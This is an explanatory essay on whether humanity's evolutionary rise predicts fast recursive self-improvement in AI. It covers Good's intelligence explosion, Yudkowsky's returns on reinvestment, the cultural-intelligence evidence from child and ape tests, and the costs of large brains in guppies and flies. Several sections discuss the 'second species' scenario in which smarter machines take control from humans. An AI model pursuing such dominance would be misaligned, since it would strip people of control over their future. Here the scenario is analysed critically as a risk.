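# Human dominance, evolution and recursive self-improvement: what the rise of one intelligent species shows about self-improving machines

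## What is the argument from human dominance?

The argument from human dominance is an attempt to forecast how fast machine intelligence could improve by looking at how human intelligence arose. One species of ape came to control most of the planet in a short evolutionary time. Proponents attribute this to intelligence and infer that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would advance even faster. Critics mostly accept the history but dispute the inference.

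### Natural selection and the human timeline

Organisms vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. As a result, traits associated with having more descendants become more common. This process is called natural selection. An organism's fitness is its expected contribution to later generations, relative to that of its rivals.

Suppose one in a hundred mice in a population has a thick coat and, for simplicity, that young mice always have their mother's coat. In cold winters the thick-coated mice leave 5% more surviving young, so the ratio of thick coats to thin ones is multiplied by 1.05 every generation. After about 94 generations half of the mice have thick coats, and after another 94 only one in a hundred has a thin coat. Selection pressure is the strength of this link between a trait and fitness. If the winters turn mild, and a thick coat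 is just as warm but now uses more food than it saves, the pressure reverses and the same arithmetic removes the trait.

The same trade-off applies to brains. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) reports that the human brain makes up roughly 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its resting energy. A larger brain therefore spreads only if it brings its owner enough extra descendants to offset the extra energy it uses.

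Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of situation. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) report that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found a similar definition throughout the cognitive sciences. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates this breadth with bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. A human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Intelligence in this sense is different from brain size. It is also different from accumulated knowledge, since a schoolchild today knows more astronomy than any Stone Age adult did but is not necessarily a better thinker.

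The human line split from the chimpanzee line some six or seven million years ago, on common estimates. Biologists call humans and their extinct relatives since that split hominins (older writing uses "hominids"). Early hominins such as *Australopithecus* walked upright but had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's. *Homo erectus* appeared around two million years ago and *Homo sapiens* around 300,000 years ago, with a brain that Yudkowsky puts at roughly four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Farming is about 10,000 years old and industry about 200. Klotz estimates that perhaps a few hundred thousand humans were alive 70,000 years ago, and there are now more than eight billion. The main animal body plans date back some 540 million years, so *Homo sapiens* has existed for less than a thousandth of the history of complex animals.

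### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, noted that humans had existed for only a small part of evolutionary history (Good, 1962). He guessed that the main difficulty in AI might therefore be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a human baby would cost many times more, but going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

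The better-known version comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Many quotations omit that condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

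Writers now use the term recursive self-improvement for the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do more of the same work. The process does not require a program to rewrite itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) applies the term even where humans still do almost all of the work, where an AI builds an entirely new system, or where the gains soon taper off. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which the process keeps accelerating until machines far exceed human ability.

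When Good writes "unquestionably", he assumes without saying so that each improvement in a machine makes another of comparable size possible. Without this, a machine that designs better machines would not produce an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, named this assumption the proportionality thesis: among systems of a certain class, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Good gives no evidence for it in this passage. The argument from human dominance can be read as an attempt to find some in human evolution, the one case where intelligence is known to have risen a long way.

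### The argument in five steps

1. Humans dominate other large animals.
2. The cause of that dominance is intelligence.
3. Intelligence gave hominins a fitness advantage that reinforced itself, so that gains in intelligence led to selection for more.
4. Improving minds did not become much harder along the way.
5. A machine that improves itself closes a loop which evolution left open, because the mind being improved is also doing the improving.

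The conclusion is that machine intelligence, once it passes some threshold, would improve at an increasing rate, and much faster than human intelligence did.

Few people dispute the first step as a statement about the present. Klotz, a critic, accepts it but objects that 300,000 years is too short a record to show that general intelligence helps a species to last. The second step is more open to dispute. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a page by Katja Grace and colleagues, sets out the case that superior cognitive ability put humans in charge, then lists reasons to doubt it. One is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any clear sense. Another is that humans plausibly owe their position to communication and stored culture rather than to what each individual can work out alone.

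The third step is a feedback loop. A slightly cleverer hominin might hunt better or make more useful allies, and so leave more descendants. Those descendants then live among cleverer rivals, where a further gain in intelligence may bring an even larger advantage. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of loop may have played a significant part in the growth of the brain. For the fourth step he relies on the fossil record, where he sees no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano attributes the speed of the human rise to a change in what evolution was selecting for.

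For the fifth, Yudkowsky's clearest example comes from a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Natural selection shaped the circuitry of the human brain, and people used that circuitry to invent farming and science, but neither invention let them rewire their own neurons. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memory. If it succeeds, it can install the new one and work on the next problem with a better mind.

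A toy calculation shows why this might matter. If steady outside pressure adds one unit of ability each round, ability runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If ability itself supplies the pressure, and each unit is no harder to gain than the last, the series becomes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Yudkowsky calls this "folding in" the curve. The result depends heavily on the argument's fourth step, because the folded-in series also flattens if each new unit is sufficiently harder to gain than the one before. He expects any self-improving mind either to stall without outside help, because its improvements are too small to matter, or to start growing fast, with only a narrow range of cases in between.

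Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) describes two imaginary observers watching evolution from outside and arguing about whether anyone could foresee the rise of humans. The sceptic has seen natural selection take millions of years over everything and sees no reason to expect brains to be different, especially on the evidence of a few hand axes. The story is a fair warning against extrapolating from an old process to a new one. It is weaker as support for the fifth step, because one past surprise does not show which new process will produce the next.

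### Power and pace

People often treat two conclusions from the human case as one. The first is that a species or machine with greater intelligence tends to get its way over those with less. The second is that improvement in intelligence speeds itself up. The argument's first two steps bear on the claim about power, while the claim about pace needs the other three.

The claim about power can be true even if the claim about pace is false. If engineers made machines slightly more intelligent every year for a century, and the machines never helped enough to speed up the work, there would be no intelligence explosion. The machines might still end up outthinking people in every field and holding roughly the position over them that people hold over chimpanzees. AI Impacts' version of the argument is only about this danger, not about speed. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse,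 2025) likewise holds that machines smarter than humans could threaten human survival whether or not they come from rapid self-improvement, although an explosion would leave less time to respond.

Humans gained power over chimpanzees without this kind of recursion. Natural selection, which has no intelligence, built the human brain over millions of years, and no hominin ever redesigned its own neural circuitry. If intelligence was the cause, human dominance is fairly direct evidence about the power intelligence gives, but only indirect evidence about the pace of self-improvement, because humans lacked the loop in the fifth step.

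### Three values of k

The dispute is over how much further improvement a gain in intelligence yields when a mind uses it to improve intelligence again. Yudkowsky calls this quantity returns on cognitive reinvestment. He introduces it with the example of a nuclear pile. He notes that uranium atoms are not intelligent and says he is using the pile only as a simple process to start from, not as an argument by analogy.

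In the pile, k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces by causing fissions. When k is below one, each chain of fissions dies out, and one starting neutron leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons in all, or ten when k is 0.9. When k is above one, the sum grows without limit.

Enrico Fermi's team crossed that line at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. They drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time, and each time the neutron count rose and levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and the count kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. k was only 1.0006, and the growth was slow because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had produced the same k, the count would have doubled every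 tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both k and the length of each round, which Ord calls the generation time and makes central to his account of intelligence explosions.

Yudkowsky then describes three positions on what k might be for minds, which he treats as points along a spectrum.

If k is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". For many problems in computer science, a linear gain in performance takes an exponential increase in computing power, so an AI that invests an amount of work w in itself might get back only log(w). Reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)). With a million units of work and natural logarithms, this raises the return from about 13.8 by only about 0.00001. In his scenario for this case, engineers can build a machine equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made and the machine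 is not worth its cost.

Yudkowsky calls the case where k is slightly above one "intelligence combustion". The evidence for it is the world economy, in which billions of intelligent people have reinvested their discoveries for decades and produced roughly exponential growth, without collapse or explosion. In this case, AI would gradually speed up growth as it took over more of the world's mental work, and no single system would contribute more than a small part of the progress. He attributes this view roughly to Hanson, who predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. Growth that fast would still leave people some time to react.

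The third case, with k far above one and short rounds, is the "intelligence explosion", which Yudkowsky defends. In this case, a machine rewrites its software or acquires more hardware, and reinvests the gains without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky cites hominin evolution as evidence. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took from *Australopithecus*, though he calls this comparison heavily oversimplified. He reads economic history as showing what happens when humans reinvest their gains without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, which an AI could do for its own equivalents.

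The fitness objection is that natural selection favours intelligence only where it leads to more descendants. How fast human minds improved therefore depended both on how strongly selection favoured intelligence and on how hard minds are to improve. Only the second factor could also apply to machines.

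## How much of human dominance comes from individual intelligence?

The second step of the argument is that human dominance comes from intelligence. Testing this claim requires some idea of what humans dominate, because they are almost negligible by several measures.

### What humans dominate

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated how much carbon each major group of organisms contains. The total is about 550 billion tonnes, of which plants hold 450 billion and bacteria 70 billion. Humans hold 0.06 billion, or about one nine-thousandth of the total. Termites hold roughly as much carbon as humans, and so does one species of Antarctic krill. Insects and other land arthropods together hold about 0.2 billion tonnes, more than three times the human figure, though the estimates for these groups are rough.

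Among mammals, however, humans and their livestock far outweigh all wild species combined. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimates the wet mass, or ordinary living weight, of humans at about 390 million tonnes and livestock at 630 million, against 20 million for all wild land mammals and 40 million for wild marine mammals. Wild species therefore make up less than 6% of the total. The figure for wild land mammals could be between 13 and 38 million tonnes, but even the top of that range is less than a tenth of the human figure.

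Total weight is a crude measure of dominance, since livestock outweigh people but don't dominate them. Cattle are numerous because people want them to be. AI Impacts uses a more direct test and argues that humans tend to get their way when they and other animals want the same land for different purposes. The test works best for animals large enough to fence in, herd or shoot. It is much less clear that humans get their way with mosquitoes or bacteria.

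This dominance came late. Klotz estimates that there were perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago, when the species was already well over 200,000 years old. If there were 300,000 of them, averaging 50 kg, they weighed 15,000 tonnes. Our World in Data puts the land mammals of 100,000 years ago at about 120 million tonnes, roughly 8,000 times as much. Figures that old are very uncertain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* notes that people often quote them without saying so. But even if the estimates were far off, people would still have been a tiny share of the total.

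In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). Since then, human biomass has risen by about 700% and wild mammal biomass has fallen by about 70%, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's figures for the same study. Seven or so generations are far too few for natural selection to have rebuilt the human brain, so something other than smarter individuals caused the eightfold growth.

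Bar-On and colleagues report that human activity contributed to the extinction of around half of all large land mammal species between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. Much of this happened before farming, when people were a tiny part of the animal life around them, so small bands of hunters already had an unusual advantage. It is hard to say how much of that advantage came from better individual brains and how much from what the hunters had learned from each other.

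### Children and apes

One way to separate individual intelligence from what people learn from others is to test humans who have not yet learned much. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) did this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* to compare two explanations of human ability. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, a larger brain improves everything, including memory, learning speed, inference and planning. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which the team favoured, humans develop special skills early in life for communicating with and learning from other people, then learn most of their other abilities from the group they grow up in.

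The two hypotheses predict different results for children who can talk but have had no schooling. If humans simply have more general intelligence, these children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If the cultural hypothesis is right, they should do better than apes on social tasks but about the same on physical ones.

The team tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. Each did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. In the physical tasks they had to track a hidden reward as it moved, compare quantities, or work out which tool would do a job. In the social tasks they had to follow someone's gaze, interpret a gesture that showed where a reward was, or solve a problem after watching a person solve it. The table shows the scores overall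 and on three of the tasks.

| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

This is close to what the cultural hypothesis predicts. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the correlations between tasks showed no general intelligence factor, meaning no single ability that would make individuals who do well on one task tend to do well on the rest. They conclude that humans and apes do not differ simply in "cerebral horsepower".

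The tie on physical tasks is less solid than the averages suggest. Children beat chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about cause and effect. They tied on that group overall only because they did so badly on the stick task, which each participant attempted just once. Without it, children average about 80% on cause and effect and chimpanzees about 63%, which would give children a lead of about five points on physical tasks overall. That is still small beside the 38-point gap on social tasks. But Herrmann and colleagues accept that the children's advantage on cause and effect points to another possibility: humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, and other people's thoughts may be just one kind of hidden cause.

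Another limitation is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the two-year-old children had most of their mental development ahead of them. Human adults would easily beat any chimpanzee at most of the physical tasks. Under the cultural hypothesis, this adult advantage comes from years of learning from others, but brain maturation could also contribute, and a test of two-year-olds can't separate the two. The apes may also have been at a disadvantage because they had to read and copy humans. The team replies that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant difference between human partners and partners of the animal's own species.

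The team also mentions that domestic dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. They offer this as support, since dogs have in a sense been bred for life among humans. But dogs have not built up a body of knowledge of their own, so doing that must take more than being good at reading others. A capable individual brain is the obvious candidate for what else is needed.

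### The collective brain

In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 men into the forest of the Isthmus of Darien, in Panama, to look for a canal route. They ignored advice from the local Cuna people. When their fishhook broke they could not make a working replacement, and they failed to build usable spears or canoes. They fired guns to signal to each other, but the high-pitched sound did not carry through the trees as the Cuna's low-pitched drums did. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Six men died before a British survey team with Cuna canoes and guides rescued the others.

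The anthropologist Joseph Henrich tells this story in Henrich (2023), *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*. Strain's men had large brains, language and a willingness to cooperate, and their ancestors had been foragers for some two million years. They lacked the techniques that the Cuna had accumulated over centuries. Henrich calls the process behind such techniques cumulative cultural evolution: each generation takes over a body of knowledge, adds to it and filters it, and passes on more than any individual could work out in a lifetime. (He thinks that the same process drove the growth of the brain.)

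People can benefit from a technique without understanding it. Traditional recipes in the Americas call for wood ash in corn meal, which releases niacin and so prevents the disease pellagra, but cooks told interviewers that adding ash was just their custom. Henrich also points to inventions that several people made at about the same time, such as calculus and the telephone. If the necessary pieces are already circulating, it matters less which genius combines them.

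Henrich bases his idea of a collective brain on this. A larger and better-connected population comes up with more new ideas, loses fewer old ones, and can therefore sustain more complex technology. Language appears to follow a similar pattern, since he reports that larger populations have more words and more distinct speech sounds.

The evidence from tools is more contested, and Tasmania is the best-known case. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about ten thousand years ago or more, and when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used far fewer kinds of tools than mainland Australians did. Henrich argues that a few thousand isolated people had too few experts for learners to copy, so difficult skills gradually decayed. Critics reply that the Tasmanians may have dropped tools they no longer needed, and that environmental demands explain the variety of hunter-gatherers' tools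 better than population size does. Comparisons between Pacific islands have tended to support Henrich, while those between hunter-gatherer groups have tended to support his critics, so the effect of population size on technology is plausible but unsettled.

The Strain story does not depend on that dispute. It shows that individual intelligence is not enough to learn to survive in an unfamiliar forest within a few months. Intelligence may still have been necessary for inventing the canoes and drums, since howler monkeys had also lived in that forest for a very long time and had no canoes.

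Hanson's view is close to Henrich's. According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson holds that the key difference between humans and chimpanzees is the ability to save and accumulate knowledge that each death used to wipe out. To see how much such a difference could explain, suppose each generation discovers ten useful techniques and passes on a fixed share, r, of everything it knows. Its stock of techniques then settles at 10/(1 − r), which is 20 if r is 0.5, 100 if r is 0.9, and 1,000 if r is 0.99. Making everyone twice as inventive would double the stock, while raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 would multiply it by ten.

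So a modest change in the brain could have had enormous consequences if it improved teaching and copying, and we could not reliably infer the size of the change from the size of its consequences. But the calculation treats inventiveness and retention as independent, and they probably are not. A cleverer learner copies difficult techniques more accurately and notices which ones are worth keeping, so greater intelligence would also raise r.

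History also supports Hanson when he plays down isolated talent. He gives the example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. This was about as good a start as any small group could hope for, yet the team did not become dramatically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argues in Hanson and Yudkowsky that this happened because effective tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart could speed up copying and pasting but could not improve the parts of the brain that come up with good arguments. Both explanations fit this one case, so we cannot use it to choose between them.

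### The second species argument

The second species argument applies the human case to AI. In AI Impacts' version, advanced AI will be a new "species" with better cognitive abilities than humans, so humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a version of this the gorilla problem, which is whether humans can keep their supremacy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the second species argument the most succinct argument for AI risk but says it is "very far from airtight logic".

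The replies that AI Impacts collects are all objections to the link between cognition and control. One is that elephants do not dominate moths. A possible answer is that the two seldom compete for anything, so an elephant has little to gain. Another is that intelligence brings control only above some level that elephants have not reached. But if intelligence made little difference to control among all the other animals, the evidence that it matters so much comes from humans alone, and nobody can check whether some other human trait was responsible.

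The argument also has to specify which cognitive abilities bring control, since calculators are far better than people at arithmetic but have no control over them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher quoted by AI Impacts, avoids this problem by referring to the kinds of task through which humans maintain and exert their control. He expects AIs to become better at those tasks. His version does not depend on whether humans gained their position through individual brilliance or through organisation and stored knowledge, provided that machines become better at whatever it was.

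This also weakens the cultural reply. If human power rests on communicating and storing information, a population of machines that does both better would have the same kind of advantage over people. The reply works better against the idea that a single machine could take over through cleverness alone. Without human knowledge and equipment, such a machine would be in the position of Strain's men after they lost their fishhook.

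### Gains that may not repeat

The cultural account is a stronger objection to the claim about pace. If humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees mainly by crossing a threshold, such as gaining the ability to pass knowledge on, the gain may have been enormous but could not be repeated. In that case, we could not expect a machine that improved its own mind to gain a lead over humans comparable to the human lead over chimpanzees.

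Yudkowsky argues both sides of this objection. People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but there are far more people, and they can talk to each other. The more of this achievement we attribute to numbers and writing, the less is left for better brains to explain. One answer is that the causes depend on one another. Chimpanzees with brain implants that let them transfer skills directly would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. That seems right, and it means that no one can assign each cause a percentage of the credit. But it shows only that human brains were necessary, not that still better brains would bring a further gain of the same size.

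Yudkowsky then suggests that humans may have barely crossed the threshold of communication, and are perhaps 1% of the way past it rather than 99%. They pass on knowledge slowly through speech and writing, and most of an expert's skill is lost when the expert dies. AIs might be able to transfer complete skills and run thousands of copies of their best thinker.

The sceptic can answer that the first 1% of pooling may have been what mattered. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a hundred million minds whose success depends on how much of their thinking they can combine. On the simplest assumption, their combined work is the number of minds multiplied by the share of thinking they pool, except that minds that pool nothing achieve no more than one mind alone. A thousand minds that pool 1% then do the work of ten, and beat a hundred million minds that pool nothing. But a thousand minds that pool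 everything do the work of only a thousand, while a hundred million that pool 1% do the work of a million.

These numbers support the sceptic's case less than they seem to. For the hundred million, raising pooling from zero to 1% multiplies the result by a million, and raising it from 1% to 100% multiplies it by another hundred. The second gain is much smaller, but a hundredfold increase would still transform any civilisation. The example does show that a small group of machines with perfect communication need not overtake a large human population.

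Yudkowsky asks why, if speech or writing was the only threshold that mattered, the printing press led to gains that seem well above those from either. Crediting the press with those gains is shaky, because the Industrial Revolution came about three centuries after Gutenberg. Hanson guesses that industry took off when the economy became large and dense enough to support networks of specialists. He also thinks that the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry each raised the growth rate by a similar factor. Either explanation implies that sharing knowledge has produced large gains more than once. But farming and industry did not need better brains, so these cases are evidence about sharing knowledge rather than about the returns on improving a mind.

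A threshold of abstraction might work the same way. Humans can grasp concepts that chimpanzees cannot represent, such as the number thirty-seven. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* includes a fictional theorem that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, which would leave nothing more to gain from generality. The idea has some support in computer science, where a simple machine with unlimited memory can simulate any other computer, given enough time.

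Yudkowsky finds this weaker than the argument from communication, with good reason. Some people try to learn linear algebra and never manage it. Such a person, if immortal and never bored, could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape, but the understanding would be on the tape, not in the person's head. Yudkowsky concedes that every future technology people can now imagine seems within reach of human abstraction. This is weak evidence, though, because people could hardly imagine a technology that depended on concepts they could not form.

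Yudkowsky's general reply is that every gain is in some sense a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains have kept coming. He accepts that early humans crossed important thresholds but doubts that such a young species has crossed all of them, especially as humans cannot expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own source code or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. This is a good argument that intelligence can rise above the human level, but it gives little indication of how hard the next threshold would be to reach. Yudkowsky also admits that claims about one-time gains are difficult to confirm or refute from growth records.

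Hanson's account raises the question of whether a future system could save something that humans now continually lose. Yudkowsky's example of thousands of copied Einsteins suggests that it could save expertise. A human expert spends decades acquiring skills that no one can fully transfer, whereas a machine's skills could be copied exactly. This would be a second large gain of the kind that Hanson thinks made humans different, and it would not require any machine to be more intelligent than the expert. The gain would happen only once, because after every machine could copy every skill, further progress would require finding new ones.

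## Does natural selection favour intelligence?

The third step of the argument assumes that intelligence raised the fitness of hominins. The fitness objection is that natural selection does not guarantee this. A change that makes an animal cleverer spreads only if the cleverness adds more surviving offspring than the change's other effects take away. Proponents of the objection conclude that the history of brains shows where intelligence raised fitness overall, but is poor evidence about how hard minds are to improve.

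The benefit also has to go to the animal whose brain uses the extra energy. If a hominin with an unusually energy-hungry brain invents a better trap and the whole band copies it, everyone eats better, but only the inventor and any relatives with the same genes have to feed the larger brain. A neighbour whose brain uses less energy but is just good enough to copy the trap may have more children. Selection among individuals can therefore favour less intelligence than would be best for the group.

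### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders use a short formula to predict how fast a trait will change:

response = heritability × selection differential, or R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is the average value of the trait among the parents, weighted by each parent's number of surviving offspring, minus the average in the whole population. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences. This formula includes only the genetic differences whose effects add together. The response, R, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

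Brain size in guppies, which are small tropical fish, has a heritability of about 0.63 (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015, *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*). If the average brain measures 100 units and a breeder uses only parents averaging 105, then S, the parents' advantage over the average, is 5, and the next generation should average about 103.15. The rest of the parents' advantage came from luck, diet and gene combinations that their young did not inherit intact.

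In the wild, S depends on births and deaths rather than on a breeder's choices. In a hypothetical species, half of the animals score 110 on some measure of problem solving and half score 90, with a heritability of 0.4. The better solvers bring home more food, so 60% of their young survive, compared with 50% for the others. But they also grow more slowly and start breeding later, so they have 8 young in a lifetime instead of 10. They therefore have 4.8 surviving young each, while the poorer solvers have 5. Weighted by surviving young, the parents' average score is 99.8, so S is −0.2 and the population's average falls by about 0.08 points per generation. Selection reduces problem-solving ability here even though it is useful to every animal that has it. If the ability raised the survival of the young to 70% instead of 60%, the better solvers would have 5.6 surviving young each and the average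 would rise by about 0.23 points per generation.

The formula also helps separate the possible reasons why most animals are only moderately good at learning. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists three. There may be no selection for better learning, there may be too little of the right kind of genetic variation for selection to work on, or the drawbacks of better learning may outweigh its benefits. In the second case h² is close to zero, and in the other two S is zero or negative. The fitness objection is about S, but if the obstacle were low h², evolution could be slow even where intelligence greatly increased fitness.

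### What a large brain costs

The adult human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and *Appraising the brain's energy budget* (Raichle and Gusnard, 2002) reports that this share stays nearly constant whatever a person is doing or thinking. A hominin therefore had to feed its brain even on days when it had nothing difficult to think about. The brain's share of resting energy is 3–4% in most mammals, about 8% in monkeys and apes, and 20–25% in adult humans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

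A child's brain uses a much larger share of the body's energy than an adult's. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used brain scans to estimate how much glucose the brain uses from birth to adulthood. At its peak in childhood, this is equivalent to 66% of the body's resting metabolism and 43% of the energy the child needs each day. The more glucose the brain uses, the more slowly the body grows. The team takes this as support for the idea that human children grow slowly because their brains leave too little energy for faster growth.

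Growing up slowly reduces fitness even if every child survives. A lineage that doubles in number every generation grows eightfold in 30 years if a generation lasts 10 years, but only fourfold if it lasts 15. A longer childhood also gives children more time to die before they can reproduce.

Large brains also make birth more difficult. A human newborn's head fits tightly in the birth canal, and the baby usually has to turn on its way through. Before modern medicine, many mothers and babies died as a result. The traditional explanation for why babies aren't born with larger brains is that upright walking limits how wide the pelvis can be. More recent work suggests that the mother's metabolism sets the limit, because she cannot feed a larger fetus for much longer. In either case, the brain has to do much of its growing after birth, while the infant needs constant care.

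### Guppies with larger brains

Comparisons between humans and other apes cannot isolate the effect of a larger brain, because much else changed too. Breeding experiments come closer. *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) describes one that started with three stocks of 75 pairs, descended from guppies caught in a river in Trinidad. From each stock, the team bred a large-brained line and a small-brained one. A guppy's brain can be weighed only after dissection, so the team let each pair produce young, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. The young of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their body length became the next generation of parents.

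After two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were 9% larger than in the small-brained lines, although the adults' bodies were the same size. Large-brained females did better on a task that involved telling numbers apart. But large-brained fish had smaller guts, by 8% in females and 20% in males, and tended to have fewer offspring. The smaller guts fit the expensive tissue hypothesis, which the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995 to explain how humans meet their brains' energy needs. Humans use about as much resting energy per kilogram as chimpanzees do, despite having brains about three times as large, and Aiello and Wheeler suggested that a smaller gut offsets the extra energy the brain uses.

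Later experiments on the same lines of fish found more disadvantages to large brains. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues, 2015) found no sign that large-brained fish made up for their smaller guts by eating more or digesting better. Large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, though they caught up by adulthood, and males showed no such difference. In *Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019), fish lived alone with plenty of food and no predators. Those from the large-brained lines survived for an average of 1,044 days, about 18% less than the 1,274 days for those from the small-brained lines.

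Large-brained female guppies survived better than small-brained ones when a predator was present. In the 2015 predation experiment, Kotrschal and colleagues put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams, with equal numbers of large- and small-brained fish of each sex. Six weeks later they added one pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors every week. After about three months, an estimated 50% of the large-brained females were still alive, against 44% of the small-brained ones. Among males the figures were 38% and 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Large-brained males probably did not benefit because they are also more colourful, which attracts females but makes them easier for predators to see.

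None of these experiments measured how many descendants a large-brained guppy leaves over its lifetime in the wild, so they do not show whether a larger brain is an advantage overall. They do suggest that the answer depends on where the fish lives. The early ageing that comes with a larger brain does not harm a guppy that a cichlid eats in its first year, but it does harm one in a pool without predators, where the larger brain is also less useful.

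Researchers also dispute how much more intelligent the large-brained fish are. Two other biologists, Healy and Rowe, challenged the claim that the number task showed better learning, and the team defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013). *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) later reported that large-brained males learned a route through a maze to a female faster. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and found no link between brain size and the strategies they used, although the lines already differed by 15.4% in brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons by the fifth generation.

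Which part of the brain grows may matter more than total brain size. A later breeding programme, involving some of the same researchers, selected guppies for the size of the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, and produced a difference of about 10% in five generations. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* reports that shoals with the larger telencephalon made decisions faster when a predator threatened. Aiello herself told National Geographic, for *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, that she was wary of extending the 2013 result beyond guppies. Different species seem to make different trade-offs for large brains, and she wanted similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

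### Flies, wasps and pheasants

Experiments on insects can select for learning directly, which avoids the question of what brain size measures. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, selected populations of flies for learning over 51 generations. The flies could lay their eggs on two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. A few hours later they had the same choice without the quinine, and the next generation came from eggs laid this time on the jelly that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered the bad taste therefore left more descendants, and the populations became better at learning.

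In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003), larvae from the populations that had evolved better learning did worse than control larvae when they had to compete for food. The larvae did not need to learn anything about bitter jellies, so the ability appears to put flies at a disadvantage even when they are not using it. Breeding flies for another trait can also reduce their ability to learn. In *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008), young flies from populations bred for long life were almost 40% worse at learning to associate a smell with an outcome.

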